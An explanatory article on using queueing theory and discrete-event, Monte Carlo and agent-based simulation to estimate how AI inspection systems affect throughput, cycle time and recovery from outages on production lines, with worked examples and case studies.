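# Using simulation to estimate the effects of AI on supply chains and production lines before deployment

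## What it means to simulate an AI deployment

A company that plans to put an AI system into a factory, warehouse or supply chain can use simulation to estimate the effect beforehand. Analysts build a computer model of the operation, run it first as the operation works today and then with the AI in place, and compare output, delays, stock and losses. The method is part of operations research, the applied mathematics of running organisations, and engineers used it to study steelworks and machine shops long before modern AI.

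Suppose a plant manager runs a line that machines, inspects and packs metal housings. A vendor offers a camera system trained on example images to spot defective housings, and the manager wants to know whether it would raise the line's output. The vendor can show that the system judges 98 percent of housings correctly.

That score is not enough to predict the effect on output, which also depends on the bottleneck, the station whose capacity limits the whole line. Suppose machining makes 45 housings an hour and the human inspector can check 50. Machining is the bottleneck, so a camera that checks 60 adds nothing to output. If machining could make 55 an hour, the inspector would be the bottleneck, and the camera would raise output from 50 to 55, a gain of only five even though it checks ten more an hour than the inspector.

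The camera's mistakes can also reduce the line's output. Suppose 10 housings in every 1,000 are defective. The camera's sensitivity (the share of defective housings it flags) is 90 percent and its specificity (the share of good ones it leaves unflagged) is 98 percent, so it flags 9 of the 10 defective housings and about 20 of the 990 good ones. Its accuracy is therefore about 98 percent, lower than the 99 percent a device would score by passing every housing without inspecting it. Someone has to re-check the 29 flagged housings by hand, which takes nearly five hours at ten minutes each. If the same technician also resets the machining station between batches, machining has to wait while they re-check housings, and the line may well produce less with the camera than without it.

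*Artificial Intelligence*, an undated white paper for smaller manufacturers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same problem in maintenance. False alarms stop machines for unnecessary checks, and staff learn to ignore the alarm. Even a correct warning achieves little if nobody has a plan for acting on it.

### What the model keeps track of

*The Basics of Simulation* (White and Ingalls, 2018) describes simulation as experimentation with a model and uses the common vocabulary. The *state* of a system is its internal condition at a given moment. On the housing line, it includes how many housings wait at each station and which stations are busy. An *event* is something that happens at a point in time and changes the state, such as a housing arriving or the inspector finishing one. *Entities* are the things that flow through the system, here the housings,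 and each has its own attributes, such as its arrival time and whether it is defective. *Resources* are things with limited capacity, such as a machine, a technician or a forklift truck.

An entity that finds its resource busy joins a *queue*. White and Ingalls distinguish this from a delay, which lasts a definite time, so the program can schedule its end as soon as it begins. The length of a wait in a queue depends on what everything else in the system is doing. The 29 flagged housings cause harm by joining a queue for a technician whom the machining station also needs.

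From the run, the analyst calculates performance measures:

- Throughput is the number of finished units per unit of time.
- Cycle time is the time a unit spends in the system, waiting included. (Car makers often use the phrase for the time each station has per vehicle, and that is how McGinnis and Rose (2017), in *History and Perspective of Simulation in Manufacturing*, use it.)
- Stock is whatever sits in the system or the warehouse, unfinished or unsold.
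- Service level is the share of demand that the operation meets on time or from stock.
- Utilisation is the share of available time that a machine or person is busy.

Measures of a production line's performance can conflict. A pile of housings in front of the packing station keeps packers working when machining breaks down, which protects throughput, but each housing waits longer, so cycle time grows. A manager who wants a better line has to specify which measure to improve before a simulation can help.

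### Three kinds of simulation

Monte Carlo simulation is the simplest of the three. The analyst chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity, draws a random value from each, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to see how the results vary. A commuter could use it to estimate the chance of being late, given a wait for the bus of 0 to 15 minutes, a ride of 20 to 35 minutes and a five-minute walk. The method suits questions about risk and cost in which the quantities simply combine. In its basic form, it doesn't model queues or other ways that people delay one another.

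Discrete-event simulation adds time and competition for resources. The program jumps from one event to the next and updates the model's state each time. White and Ingalls give the example of a retailer's call centre. Callers choose between car stereos and other products, wait for a sales representative who handles that type, and get a busy signal if more than ten people are already on hold. The manager wants the smallest staff with which fewer than 2 percent of waits exceed a minute and fewer than 3 percent of calls get a busy signal. The question about the housing line has the same form. Service times are usually drawn at random, so these models include Monte Carlo sampling.

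An agent-based simulation models separate decision-makers, each following its own rules, and the overall result comes from their interaction. Macal and North (2010), in *Tutorial on agent-based modelling and simulation*, describe it as a way to observe the collective effects of agents' behaviour. For example, households might each buy one pack of toilet paper a week from a supermarket, but three if the shelf looks half empty. A single late delivery can then strip the shelves, even though nobody uses more paper than before and no rule specifies a shortage. This kind of pattern is called emergent behaviour, and it is the subject of *Agent-Based Simulation Tutorial* (Chan, Son and Macal, 2010). Agent-based simulation suits supply chains because suppliers, manufacturers and shops each see only part of the picture and respond to one another's orders.

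Modellers do not always choose well between the two. In *License to Simulate*, Moroni, Gallo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 58 journal articles that modelled supply chains with agents and judged that almost 64 percent lacked the features that would justify the method. Agents that neither influence one another nor adapt only react to stimuli. Those stimuli are discrete events, so a discrete-event model would have been enough. Moroni and colleagues do not call the studies' results wrong, but they argue that using agents in these cases makes the model harder to interpret and leads readers to expect findings about how the system evolves. Because the classification depends on their own reading of each article, the exact percentage deserves less weight than the test behind it.

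"Agent" has two meanings here, which causes confusion. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) distinguishes agent-based modelling, which imitates supply-chain behaviour for what-if analysis, from software agents that negotiate, order and act in the real supply chain. A company might well use an agent-based model to test its software agents.

Sometimes simulation is unnecessary. White and Ingalls prefer an exact mathematical solution when a model has one, but note that complex systems almost never do. To calculate the housing line's long-run output, the manager only had to find the smallest of three capacities. Average cycle time can also be calculated directly, using Little's law, which states that the average number of units in a system equals the average arrival rate times the average time each unit spends there. A line that finishes 45 housings an hour with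 180 on the floor therefore has an average cycle time of four hours.

Queueing theory goes further. If housings reach a single inspector at random at an average rate λ, and inspection times vary randomly (following the exponential distribution) around an average that allows μ housings an hour, the average wait in the queue is

λ / (μ(μ − λ)).

With λ = 45 and μ = 50, the wait is 0.18 hours, or about 11 minutes. A camera that raises μ to 60 cuts the wait by nearly three quarters, to 3 minutes, without changing throughput. A manager with impatient customers may value the shorter wait more than higher throughput.

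The formula holds over the long run, once the averages have settled into a steady state. McGinnis and Rose warn that planners who rely on conservation of flow or Little's law can reach wrong conclusions, because manufacturing systems are rarely in a steady state. Machines break down, batches arrive unevenly, shifts change, and technicians get called away. When several of these affect the answer, simulation is usually the practical choice.

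### Running the operation with and without the AI

A trial on the real line would be a more direct test, but it costs money and puts production at risk. *Introduction to Simulation* (Banks, 1999) puts the typical cost of a simulation study at well under 1 percent of the cost of implementing the design it examines. Banks worked for a simulation company, and the figure fits new buildings and conveyor systems better than a camera, which may cost little more than the study.

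The procedure is much the same for every simulation method. Analysts first model the operation as it runs now and check this *baseline* model, for example by comparing its throughput with the plant's records. They then create the *AI scenario* by changing only the part of the model that the AI would take over, leaving demand, breakdowns and staffing as they were. They run both models, and the difference between the results is the estimated effect of the AI.

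Simulating the baseline is useful even when the plant has records of its actual output, because every model leaves things out. Suppose the model ignores short stoppages and so overstates throughput by 3 percent. A simulated line with the camera would then show a 3 percent gain over the plant's records even if the camera did nothing. Most of that error cancels when the comparison is with a simulated baseline, but only to the extent that the omission affects both versions equally, which it would not if the camera caused short stoppages of its own.

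*Secrets of Successful Simulation Studies* (Law, 2025) divides a simulation study into ten steps. Programming takes 25 to 50 percent of the effort in a sound study, less than outsiders expect. Much of the rest goes into finding out how the operation runs and writing down the assumptions in a document that managers and machine operators can correct line by line. In one of Law's own studies, a manufacturer of paper products had two machines of a certain type at a plant and wanted a third. Law's team simulated the plant with two machines, compared the results with the real plant's throughput and machine utilisation, and then simulated it with three. The plant turned out not to need the third machine to meet its requirements.

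An AI inspector takes the place of the third machine in this scheme. The plant had records of speed and breakdowns for the two similar machines it already owned, but it has none for a camera it has never used. It has to estimate the camera's speed and error rates, and what staff will do with its flags, from other sources, and those estimates are partly guesses until someone has tried the system on that line.

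A finished model can help with more than one purchase decision. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a discrete-event simulator for the computing clusters that run AI workloads, lists three uses for such models: checking whether a given configuration is adequate, learning which parameters matter most, and finding the best settings. For the housing line, the second use might be to compare the benefit of higher specificity with that of a second technician, and the third might be to choose the camera's threshold for raising a flag.

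### From steelworks to industrial AI

Factory simulation is about as old as business computing. *A History of Simulation Development in the United Kingdom* (Hollocks, 2017) gives a first-hand account of its development in Britain. Around 1957 the United Steel Companies in Sheffield recruited K. D. Tocher, who soon had to model one of the firm's steel plants. Because the plants had different furnaces, Tocher designed a general program that could represent any of them after a change of parameters. The General Simulation Program, conceived in 1957 and published in 1960, was by Hollocks's account the first identifiable specialist package of its kind. It was slow, and Hollocks recalls spending evenings and nights minding a computer that took half an hour to simulate a week.

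The models of that period were too crude to schedule a real machine shop. According to McGinnis and Rose, the people who built them knew this and valued them for broader lessons, such as which rules for choosing the next job worked well. Faster computers and ready-made software later let people attempt more. The *International Journal of Production Research* published 9 papers on manufacturing simulation in the 1960s and 796 between 2010 and 2015. McGinnis and Rose attribute the appeal to the "virtual factory," in which managers can try out decisions at low cost and no risk. They sort the questions simulation addresses into two groups, what resources a factory needs and how to control the flow through it. Questions about an AI inspector fall into the first group, and questions about an AI scheduler into the second.

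*Shaping Tomorrow's Factories* (Akcay, Laroque and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten years of manufacturing papers from the simulation field's main conference. It finds that the leading recent theme is digital twins, which are models kept in step with the real plant using live data, and that the papers have focused intensely on AI in the last two years.

NIST makes the plainest case that AI in factories needs this kind of assessment. Its *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Management and Metrology (IAIMM)*, a research project on measuring such systems, defines industrial AI as fulfilling an explicit need of some larger system, within that system's limits. The AI's performance therefore has "no meaning outside the context of its impact on a system and users". This is a sound rule for deciding whether to buy a camera, but it is too strong if taken literally, since nobody could simulate the camera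 without first knowing its sensitivity and specificity. The white paper for smaller manufacturers applies the rule by saying that a plant that wants more output should measure output, and one that wants less downtime should compare the time between failures before and after the AI is installed.

The value of an AI system is especially hard to measure when the system warns of failing machines, because its benefit comes from breakdowns that do not happen, and a plant's records do not include those. In *Procedural Guide for System-Level Impact Evaluation of Industrial Artificial Intelligence-Driven Technologies* (2021), Sharp, Dadfarnia and colleagues proposed valuing such a system by how much it changes the likelihood of good and bad events, weighed against the cost of the system and of its errors. They tested the procedure only on invented cases. NIST notes in its summary of the guide that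 a company should first ask whether the process would benefit from monitoring, because some do not.

An analyst can simulate the same month with and without the AI, then count the hours saved when a failure that stops the line in the baseline doesn't occur in the AI scenario. NIST's project has built an open-source discrete-event simulator of multistage production and machine maintenance for testing algorithms of this kind.

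## How a discrete-event model works, on a three-station line

A discrete-event simulator repeats a few simple steps many thousands of times, and on a small line the first few repetitions can be done by hand. The example line cuts parts to size, inspects them and packs them. Parts arrive at random, 54 an hour on average, or one every 66.7 seconds. On average, cutting takes 50 seconds, inspection by a person takes 60 and packing takes 55. The plant is considering an AI camera that would reduce the average inspection time to 30 seconds. Each station works on one part at a time, in order of arrival, and has unlimited room for a queue. This example assumes the camera makes no mistakes, because its errors enter a model as separate inputs.

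### The clock and the event list

The program stores the current simulated time (the clock), the state of the line, and an event list, also known as the calendar, which holds every event it has scheduled but not yet processed. *Next-Event Simulation*, a textbook chapter, sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Set the clock to zero, set the starting state (usually an empty line) and put the first arrival on the event list.
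2. Find the earliest event on the list, move the clock to its time and update the state.
3. Schedule any events that follow from it. If a part has just started cutting, for example, draw a random cutting time and schedule the moment when cutting ends.
4. Stop if a chosen condition holds, such as the end of a simulated week. Otherwise return to step 2.

The clock moves only from event to event, so the program uses no computing time on periods when nothing happens. This is partly why the line simulator in *Digital Twin-based Smart Manufacturing* (2025), which includes slow workers, absences and machine breakdowns, runs hundreds of times faster than real time.

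The program also doesn't need a full list of arrivals in advance, because each arrival schedules the next. When two events fall at the same instant, the program needs a rule for which goes first. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira built SimuLean, a simulator for AI agents to use (*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, 2026). It processes simultaneous events in the order it scheduled them, so repeating a run gives exactly the same result.

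The working times in the example follow the exponential distribution, in which most times are short and a few are very long. With a mean of 60 seconds, 63 percent of inspections take less than a minute and about one in 20 takes more than three. To draw a time, the program generates a random number between 0 and 1, takes its natural logarithm and multiplies the result by minus the mean. A random number of 0.19 gives an inspection of about 100 seconds. Working times on most real machines vary much less, so exponential times tend to overstate waiting.

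### The first three parts

Suppose the program has drawn the following times, in seconds. Part 4 will arrive at 200.

| Part | Arrives at | Cutting | Inspection | Packing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 110 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

The next table shows the run's first nine events. Each station column gives the number of the part being processed, with waiting parts in brackets.

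| Clock | Event | Cutting | Inspection | Packing | Event list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Part 1 arrives | 1 | – | – | 25: part 2 arrives; 40: part 1 finishes cutting |
| 25 | Part 2 arrives | 1 (2) | – | – | 40: part 1 finishes cutting; 110: part 3 arrives |
| 40 | Part 1 finishes cutting | 2 | 1 | – | 100: part 2 finishes cutting; 110: part 3 arrives; 140: part 1 finishes inspection |
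| 100 | Part 2 finishes cutting | – | 1 (2) | – | 110: part 3 arrives; 140: part 1 finishes inspection |
| 110 | Part 3 arrives | 3 | 1 (2) | – | 130: part 3 finishes cutting; 140: part 1 finishes inspection; 200: part 4 arrives |
| 130 | Part 3 finishes cutting | – | 1 (2, 3) | – | 140: part 1 finishes inspection; 200: part 4 arrives |
| 140 | Part 1 finishes inspection | – | 2 (3) | 1 | 170: part 1 finishes packing; 190: part 2 finishes inspection; 200: part 4 arrives |
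| 170 | Part 1 finishes packing | – | 2 (3) | – | 190: part 2 finishes inspection; 200: part 4 arrives |
| 190 | Part 2 finishes inspection | – | 3 | 2 | 200: part 4 arrives; 260: part 2 finishes packing; 270: part 3 finishes inspection |

The program collects statistics as it runs. When a part leaves, it records the cycle time, which is 170 seconds for part 1. To average a quantity over time, such as the number of parts on the line, it multiplies each value by how long that value lasted, adds the results and divides by the elapsed time. One part was on the line for the first 25 seconds, two for the next 85, three for the next 60 and two for the last 20. The total is 415 part-seconds over 190 seconds, an average of 2.2 parts. The inspector was busy for 150 of the 190 seconds, a utilisation of 79 percent.

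The camera run replaces the inspector with the camera and keeps everything else the same, including the random numbers. The three inspections now take 50, 25 and 40 seconds. The parts leave the line at 120, 195 and 245 seconds instead of 170, 260 and 320, and their mean cycle time falls from 205 seconds to 142. In the manual run no part waited for packing. In the camera run part 3 finishes inspection at 170 seconds and waits 25 seconds while part 2 is in packing, so some of the queue has moved from inspection to packing.

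Reusing the random numbers ensures that neither version gets luckier arrivals. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira make this easy by giving each station its own stream of random numbers, so that a change at one station doesn't alter the draws at the others. Three parts are still far too few for an estimate, and White and Ingalls warn that even a complete run gives only one random result, so analysts repeat the run and average the results.

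### Little's law

The 415 part-seconds also show why Little's law holds. In symbols, the law is

L = λW,

where L is the average number of parts on the line, λ (lambda) the average number of arrivals per unit of time and W the average time a part spends there. Dividing 415 by the 190 seconds gives L. Dividing it by the three parts gives W, here 138 seconds each so far. Multiplying W by the arrival rate, three parts in 190 seconds, gives L again.

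The physical reason, given in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011), is that an item counted in the queue is also accumulating waiting time at that moment. The law therefore holds exactly for any observed period, whatever the order in which a station takes its parts, and even if arrivals speed up at noon and slow down at night. However, it describes what has already happened. Little calls this being "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business", and the National Academies' *Are There 'Laws' of Manufacturing?* (1992) classes the law as a mathematical tautology with useful applications. The law cannot predict the effect of a camera until somebody has estimated W or L another way. It is still useful as a check, because a simulation whose three averages disagree with it has a bug or has measured them inconsistently.

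### Kingman's approximation

The British mathematician John Kingman supplied such a route in 1961, with an approximation for the average wait in front of a single station:

wait ≈ (ca² + cs²)/2 × u/(1 − u) × ts.

Here ts is the mean service time, the average time the station works on a part. The utilisation u is ts divided by the mean time between arrivals. The irregularity of arrivals, ca, is the standard deviation of the times between arrivals divided by their mean, and cs is the same ratio for the service times. Each is 0 when the times are all equal and 1 when they follow an exponential distribution.

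The middle factor makes the average wait rise steeply as a station gets busier. It is 1 at 50 percent utilisation, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. For the manual inspector, u is 60/66.7 = 0.9 and the first factor is 1, so the average wait is 1 × 9 × 60 = 540 seconds.

With exponential times, the approximation is exact for the first station. It is also exact for the other two because of a theorem Paul Burke published in 1956, which shows that, in the long run, parts leave such a station in the same random pattern in which they arrived. Each station can therefore be analyzed separately, as long as the queues have unlimited room.

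| Station | Capacity per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait (s) | Wait plus work (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | 72 | 75% | 150 | 200 |
| Inspection, manual | 60 | 90% | 540 | 600 |
| Inspection, AI | 120 | 45% | 25 | 55 |
| Packing | 65.5 | 82.5% | 259 | 314 |

With manual inspection, the line can finish at most 60 parts an hour. The camera is twice as fast as the inspector, but it raises the maximum by only about 9 percent, to about 65, because packing becomes the bottleneck. Only 54 parts arrive an hour, so the line finishes 54 an hour with or without the camera. The camera does cut mean cycle time by about half, from 1,114 seconds to 569, so by Little's law the average number of parts on the line falls from 16.7 to 8.5.

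The plant could use the spare capacity to take more orders, but that would cancel most of the reduction in cycle time. At 60 arrivals an hour, the line with the camera has a mean cycle time of 1,020 seconds, including 660 seconds at packing.

Some parts wait much longer than average. Lecture notes from the Technion in Israel describe another of Kingman's results, that waiting times are roughly exponentially distributed at high utilisation. One in ten parts reaching the manual inspector goes straight in, and the rest wait ten minutes on average. About one in 22 of all parts reaching the inspector waits more than half an hour. For a plant that promises delivery times, the camera's main benefit may be eliminating these long waits.

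The irregularity factor matters too, since a camera is likely to be steadier than a person. If every inspection took exactly 30 seconds, cs would be 0 and the wait for the camera would halve to 12 seconds. Parts would also reach packing more evenly. A common approximation for the irregularity of departures is

cd² = u²cs² + (1 − u²)ca²,

which gives 0.80 here instead of 1 and shortens the wait at packing from 259 seconds to about 233.

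### How far to trust the formula

Kingman's approximation becomes more accurate as utilisation approaches 100 percent, and it applies only in the steady state. Rükgauer and Fabeck (2020), in *Challenges in using the Kingman Equation for Prediction and Validation*, compared it with simulations of a single station in Plant Simulation, a commercial package. At 90 percent utilisation, the formula predicted an average queue of 2.70 parts and the simulation gave 2.58. At 99.9 percent, the formula predicted 333 parts and the simulation gave 61, which puzzled them because the formula should be most accurate near full utilisation. They suspected rounding errors in the software and advised against using such formulas to check simulations.

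The length of the run is a more likely cause. At 99.9 percent utilisation, a queue that starts empty takes millions of simulated minutes to grow to its long-run average, and these runs covered 200,000. Rükgauer and Fabeck's own version in the statistical language R simulated 10 million parts, or about 100 million minutes, and gave 336.

When utilisation is moderate and there is enough data, the formulas are a good test of a simulator. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared 15 results from their simulator with exact queueing theory, using 100 runs of each model. Twelve of the exact values fell within the simulation's 95 percent confidence interval, and the other three differed from the simulated values by no more than 0.5 percent.

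The manual inspector's queue takes roughly six hours to approach its long-run average. If the line starts every eight-hour shift empty, its mean cycle time therefore stays below 1,114 seconds, and the camera saves less time than the formulas predict.

### When the AI station stops for two hours

Suppose the camera system fails and nobody inspects by hand. Packing soon runs out of work. Cutting continues, so 54 parts an hour pile up in front of inspection, and after two hours about 108 are waiting.

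Once the camera restarts, it inspects 120 parts an hour while 54 more arrive, so the pile shrinks by 66 an hour and is gone in just over an hour and a half. A screen that displays only the inspection station then shows no backlog. But most of the pile has moved to packing, where about 89 parts are waiting because packing has been receiving 120 an hour and finishing 65. Packing now finishes only 11.5 more parts an hour than it receives, so its queue takes almost eight more hours to clear. The line needs about 9.4 hours after the restart to recover from a two-hour stop.

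This calculation treats the parts as a steady flow at average rates and ignores the few parts that normally wait at each station. With exponential times, the average recovery time is about the same, but individual recoveries vary with a standard deviation of about three hours, so a recovery of six or twelve hours would not be unusual.

A two-hour absence of the manual inspector would be worse. Inspection would be the bottleneck and would reduce the backlog by only six parts an hour, so recovery would take 18 hours. The comparison changes if someone can stand in for the camera. An inspector who takes over after half an hour finds 27 parts waiting and reduces the backlog to 18 by the time the camera returns. Packing then clears those 18 in about 1.6 hours.

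Frequent outages can cancel the camera's benefit. In each outage, the backlog climbs to 108 parts over two hours and falls back over 9.4 hours, adding about 617 part-hours of waiting. In normal running, the camera keeps an average of 8.2 fewer parts on the line. Dividing 617 by 8.2 gives 75, so one such outage in every 75 hours of running cancels the benefit. If outages came more often and nobody stood in, parts would take longer on average than with an inspector who never stopped.

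### What simulation adds

The formulas above assume unlimited queues, round-the-clock running and parts that pass every station once. Real lines break all of these assumptions, often together.

**Finite buffers.** A buffer is the space for parts between two stations. If only three parts fit between inspection and packing, an inspector who finishes a part while the space is full has to hold it and stop, which modellers call blocking. At other moments packing stands idle because nothing has reached it. For two stations with exponential times and a first station that never runs out of parts, there is still an exact formula. With r as the speed of the first station divided by that of the second, and b as the number of spaces, the second station is idle for a share

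1/(1 + r + r² + … + r^(b+2))

of the time. With three spaces, packing is idle 20 percent of the time behind the manual inspector and 2 percent behind the camera. The inspector and packing can together finish at most 52 parts an hour, against 64 for the camera and packing. The manual line could not keep up with 54 arrivals at all, so the camera would raise throughput after all, even though it made no difference to throughput when the queues had unlimited room.

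No comparably short formula covers the line once the cutting station, with its own limited space, is added. The simulation program needs only one extra condition, which checks whether there is room before a part moves on. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira included a line of this kind, with four machines and three spaces between each machine and the next, among the 18 tasks they set AI agents. Across those tasks, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 built valid models in 93 of 108 attempts, typically in about two minutes. Most of the invalid models ran without an error message but gave wrong answers. People make such mistakes too. When the two researchers built models for two of the tasks by hand, one of them typed the mean of an exponentially distributed time into a field meant for its rate.

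**Breakdowns and shifts.** To include breakdowns, the modeller adds two kinds of event, a failure and the end of a repair. The program also needs a rule for a part that is unfinished when the station stops. In SimuLean, a failure, a break or the end of a shift pauses work on the part, which later resumes where it left off. NIST's *SimPROCESD* also models gradual wear, so users can compare maintenance policies on a line with finite buffers.

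Shifts also change the outage calculation. If the camera fails four hours into an eight-hour shift, about 85 parts are still waiting when arrivals stop, and packing needs 1.3 hours of overtime. A manager could work out that case on paper, but not the average over a year of failures at random times, with a packer off sick in some weeks.

Parts that fail inspection often return to an earlier station for rework. *Joint optimization for production operations considering reworking* (2024) notes that this reduces the throughput of the whole system. If one in ten parts reaching inspection goes back to cutting, including parts already reworked, inspection receives 54/0.9 = 60 parts an hour. That is exactly the manual inspector's capacity, so with random times the queue never reaches a steady length. The camera has ample capacity, but mean cycle time with it rises from 569 to 714 seconds, mostly because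 the cutting station is busier.

That figure still comes from a formula that treats repeated cuts like first cuts. If reworked parts jump the queue or need a longer cut, the formula no longer applies. *Next-Event Simulation* shows that, in a simulation of a single station, sending some jobs back takes one extra "if" statement. It is harder to estimate what share to send back, which on a line with an AI inspector depends partly on the inspector's false alarms.

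Each addition also needs data. In discrete-event simulation of production lines, results are sensitive to the input data and the right level of detail is hard to decide, according to the review *Digital Twins and Their Applications in Modeling Different Levels of Manufacturing Systems* (2025).

### Two factories that simulated first

In *Factory Flow Simulation and Ramp-up Optimisation*, Franchino, Kandemir and Zamarco simulated a machining cell that GKN Aerospace was considering for its plant at Filton in England. The cell involved new machines and automation but no AI. Each part passes through two to five machining stages. Before each stage, operators usually have to mount a particular fixture on a pallet to hold the part. A shuttle carries the pallets between a storage rack, a loading station and the machines. Pallets are therefore a limited resource, like the machines.

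The model had two machines, one loading station and three operators, and ran 24 hours a day, five days a week. The baseline was the new cell with the plant's current workload. Two other scenarios raised the machining work by 24 percent, towards a target of 25 percent higher monthly throughput by 2027. The actual hours are confidential, so the table gives them as multiples of the baseline.

| | Baseline | More work, 14 pallets | More work, 16 pallets |
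|---|---|---|---|
| Parts to make | 19 | 29 | 29 |
| Monthly machining work (baseline = 1) | 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Pallets | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| Parts completed | 100% | 98.94% | 100% |
| Time to finish all parts (baseline = 1) | 1 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Machine utilisation | 33.6% | 40.5% | 40.6% |

The cell took on 24 percent more machining in only 7 or 8 percent more time. Breakdowns and absent operators leave the machines available for only 50 to 60 percent of the time, by the paper's estimate, so at 40 percent utilisation the cell has less spare capacity than it appears to.

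The evidence for 16 pallets is weaker. One late part in 94 would produce a shortfall of 1.06 percent, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show whether the two extra pallets or chance made the difference. It also leaves for later work how the results change with machine availability. GKN's experts reviewed the outputs and an animation of the parts moving through the cell, but there was no working cell whose records they could compare with the model. Because the baseline is the new cell, the study estimates how well that cell copes with growth, not how much it improves on GKN's current machines.

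In *The Role of Digital Transformation in Manufacturing* (2025), De Felice, De Luca and colleagues modelled an existing line as their baseline, in an Italian factory that makes aluminium cabinets for electric-car chargers. They timed each activity eight times and assumed that any duration between the shortest and the longest was equally likely. Demand was around 500 cabinets a month. In 2022 the model's monthly output differed from the real output by about four cabinets on average, though the standard deviation of the monthly differences was 33.

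In the simulated line, welding and adjusting took about an hour each, while the other activities took around 20 minutes. The machines before them spent much of their time blocked. De Felice and colleagues then simulated a welding robot that needs 12 minutes, an adjustment system that needs 15, and buffers 40 percent larger. Monthly output rose by 70 percent, far less than the four- or fivefold increase in speed at the two stations. Both of their scenarios combined the new equipment with larger buffers, so the results do not separate their effects. The 70 percent is also a forecast, since the company was only bringing the robot into operation when the paper appeared and had not yet enlarged the buffers.

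*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm with a camera and defect-detection software, installed on a working line for kitchen hoods in Turkey. Measured inspection time fell from 82 seconds per hood to 61, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. If the station handles one hood at a time, its capacity rose from about 44 hoods an hour to 59. That could raise the line's output by as much as a third, but only if final inspection was the bottleneck. The paper does not report the line's output.

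To estimate it, a simulation would need the speeds of the neighbouring stations, the space between them, and the time the remaining operator spends checking the detector's flags by eye. The operator checks every flagged spot. The detector was right about 85 percent of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods.

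## Representing the AI system and the people who use it

The detector on the Turkish hood line was right about 85 percent of the time, and a company considering such a system often knows little else about it. But for every part that reaches the station, a simulation has to determine how long the AI takes, what answer it gives, whether the answer is right, and what the operator then does. Analysts can represent the AI in four ways, which differ mainly in how much of the real system must already exist.

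### Four ways to put an AI into the model

The simplest way to represent an AI system in a simulation is to change an input. In the example line, the camera was represented only by a mean inspection time of 30 seconds instead of 60. Analysts can change an error rate in the same way. *Machine learning augmented diagnostic testing to identify sources of variability* (2024) does this for cattle herds, which vets check for tuberculosis with a skin test. The researchers trained a model to improve on the test's results, partly by using each herd's record of earlier tests and outbreaks. It raised herd-level sensitivity from 63.8 to 78.4 percent with specificity unchanged. They then took an existing type of simulation, in which infection passes within and between herds in Derbyshire and Devon, and made the test on each animal 13.6 percent more sensitive. They also tried keeping sensitivity unchanged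 and raising specificity from 89.5 to 95.3 percent. With higher specificity, the simulated numbers of outbreaks and of cattle testing positive fell in both areas.

Representing the AI system only by changing values already in the model, such as the time a task takes, requires one or two numbers and very little programming, but it leaves out any new work that the AI creates. On the housing line, a model that only shortened the inspection time would never send a flagged housing to the technician.

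*Synthetic predictions* fill that gap. The program generates the AI's answers at random, using whatever sensitivity and specificity the analyst chooses. Suppose 1 percent of housings are defective and the camera has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. For each housing, the program draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. The housing is defective if the first number is below 0.01. The camera flags a defective housing if the second number is below 0.90, and a good housing if the second number is above 0.98. Draws of 0.004 and 0.93 therefore produce a missed defect. Draws of 0.41 and 0.985 produce a false alarm, which joins the technician's queue.

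Simulation can also estimate the time people spend checking an AI's predictions. *Simulation-Based Optimization of User Interfaces for Quality-Assuring Machine Learning Model Predictions* (2021) describes a simulator that starts from a confusion matrix, a table of how many cases of each kind a model gets right and wrong. The simulator generates a sequence of predicted labels and their true answers, simulates the viewing and clicking a person does to check the labels, and adds up the time.

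Synthetic predictions need no AI, so a company can use them before it buys or builds a system. Their weakness is that errors are independent and every case is equally hard. A real inspection camera may detect all the large cracks and miss only hairline ones that hardly matter, or the reverse.

Once a trained model exists, analysts can *replay* it by running it on past records and feeding its answers into the simulation in the original order. The simulated errors then occur where the AI makes them. The records must come from a period that the developers did not use for training, and at each step the AI may receive only the information that staff had at the time. Even then, the replay covers only one stretch of history, which the old way of working shaped. For example, a shop's sales records don't show demand for a product after it sold out, so a replay based on them underestimates the benefit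 of an AI that would have kept it in stock.

The most complete way to represent an AI system is to connect the actual software to the simulator and let it make decisions there. This works well for an ordering program or a language model that places orders, because both read numbers, such as stock and recent sales, that a simulator can supply. A camera system is harder to test this way because someone has to produce realistic images. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes the resulting problem as the sim-to-real gap. Simulators tend to leave out friction, changes in light, sensor delays and rare events, and their data is cleaner than a factory's. Developers who train AI in simulators try to narrow the gap by varying the simulated conditions. In one case that Liu and David cite, a robotic hand learned to handle simulated objects whose size, mass and friction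 kept changing, and the skill carried over to the physical hand.

Such variation helps the AI handle real conditions, but the estimate of its benefit still depends on the simulator. If the developers trained the AI in the same simulator that the company uses to test it, the AI is likely to perform better in the test than in real operations, because it has already practised under the test conditions.

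### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A vendor's accuracy figure usually comes from a fixed set of test cases. It omits at least five things that can change the result on a line. The numbers below are for the example line, with 54 parts an hour. They assume that 1 percent of parts are defective, the camera's specificity is 98 percent, and re-checking a flagged part takes ten minutes.

- **Speed.** Suppose the camera takes 16 seconds for most parts but five minutes for one in 20, perhaps because it sends difficult images to a remote server. The mean is still about 30 seconds. By Kingman's formula, however, the average wait in front of the camera rises from 25 seconds to about 65.
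- **Downtime.** An accuracy test counts only the images that the camera processed. On the example line, a two-hour outage in every 75 hours cancels the camera's whole saving in cycle time if nobody stands in, because the backlog has to get through packing as well as inspection.
- **Errors that cluster.** In a 40-hour week, the camera raises about 43 false alarms. If they come evenly, the technician gets about one an hour. If they all come from one two-hour batch of unusually shiny parts, the technician faces more than seven hours of re-checking. The accuracy is the same in both cases. Missed defects can cluster too. With independent errors and a sensitivity of 90 percent, the chance of missing five defects in a row is 1 in 100,000, but a camera that has never seen a certain kind of defect may miss all of them.
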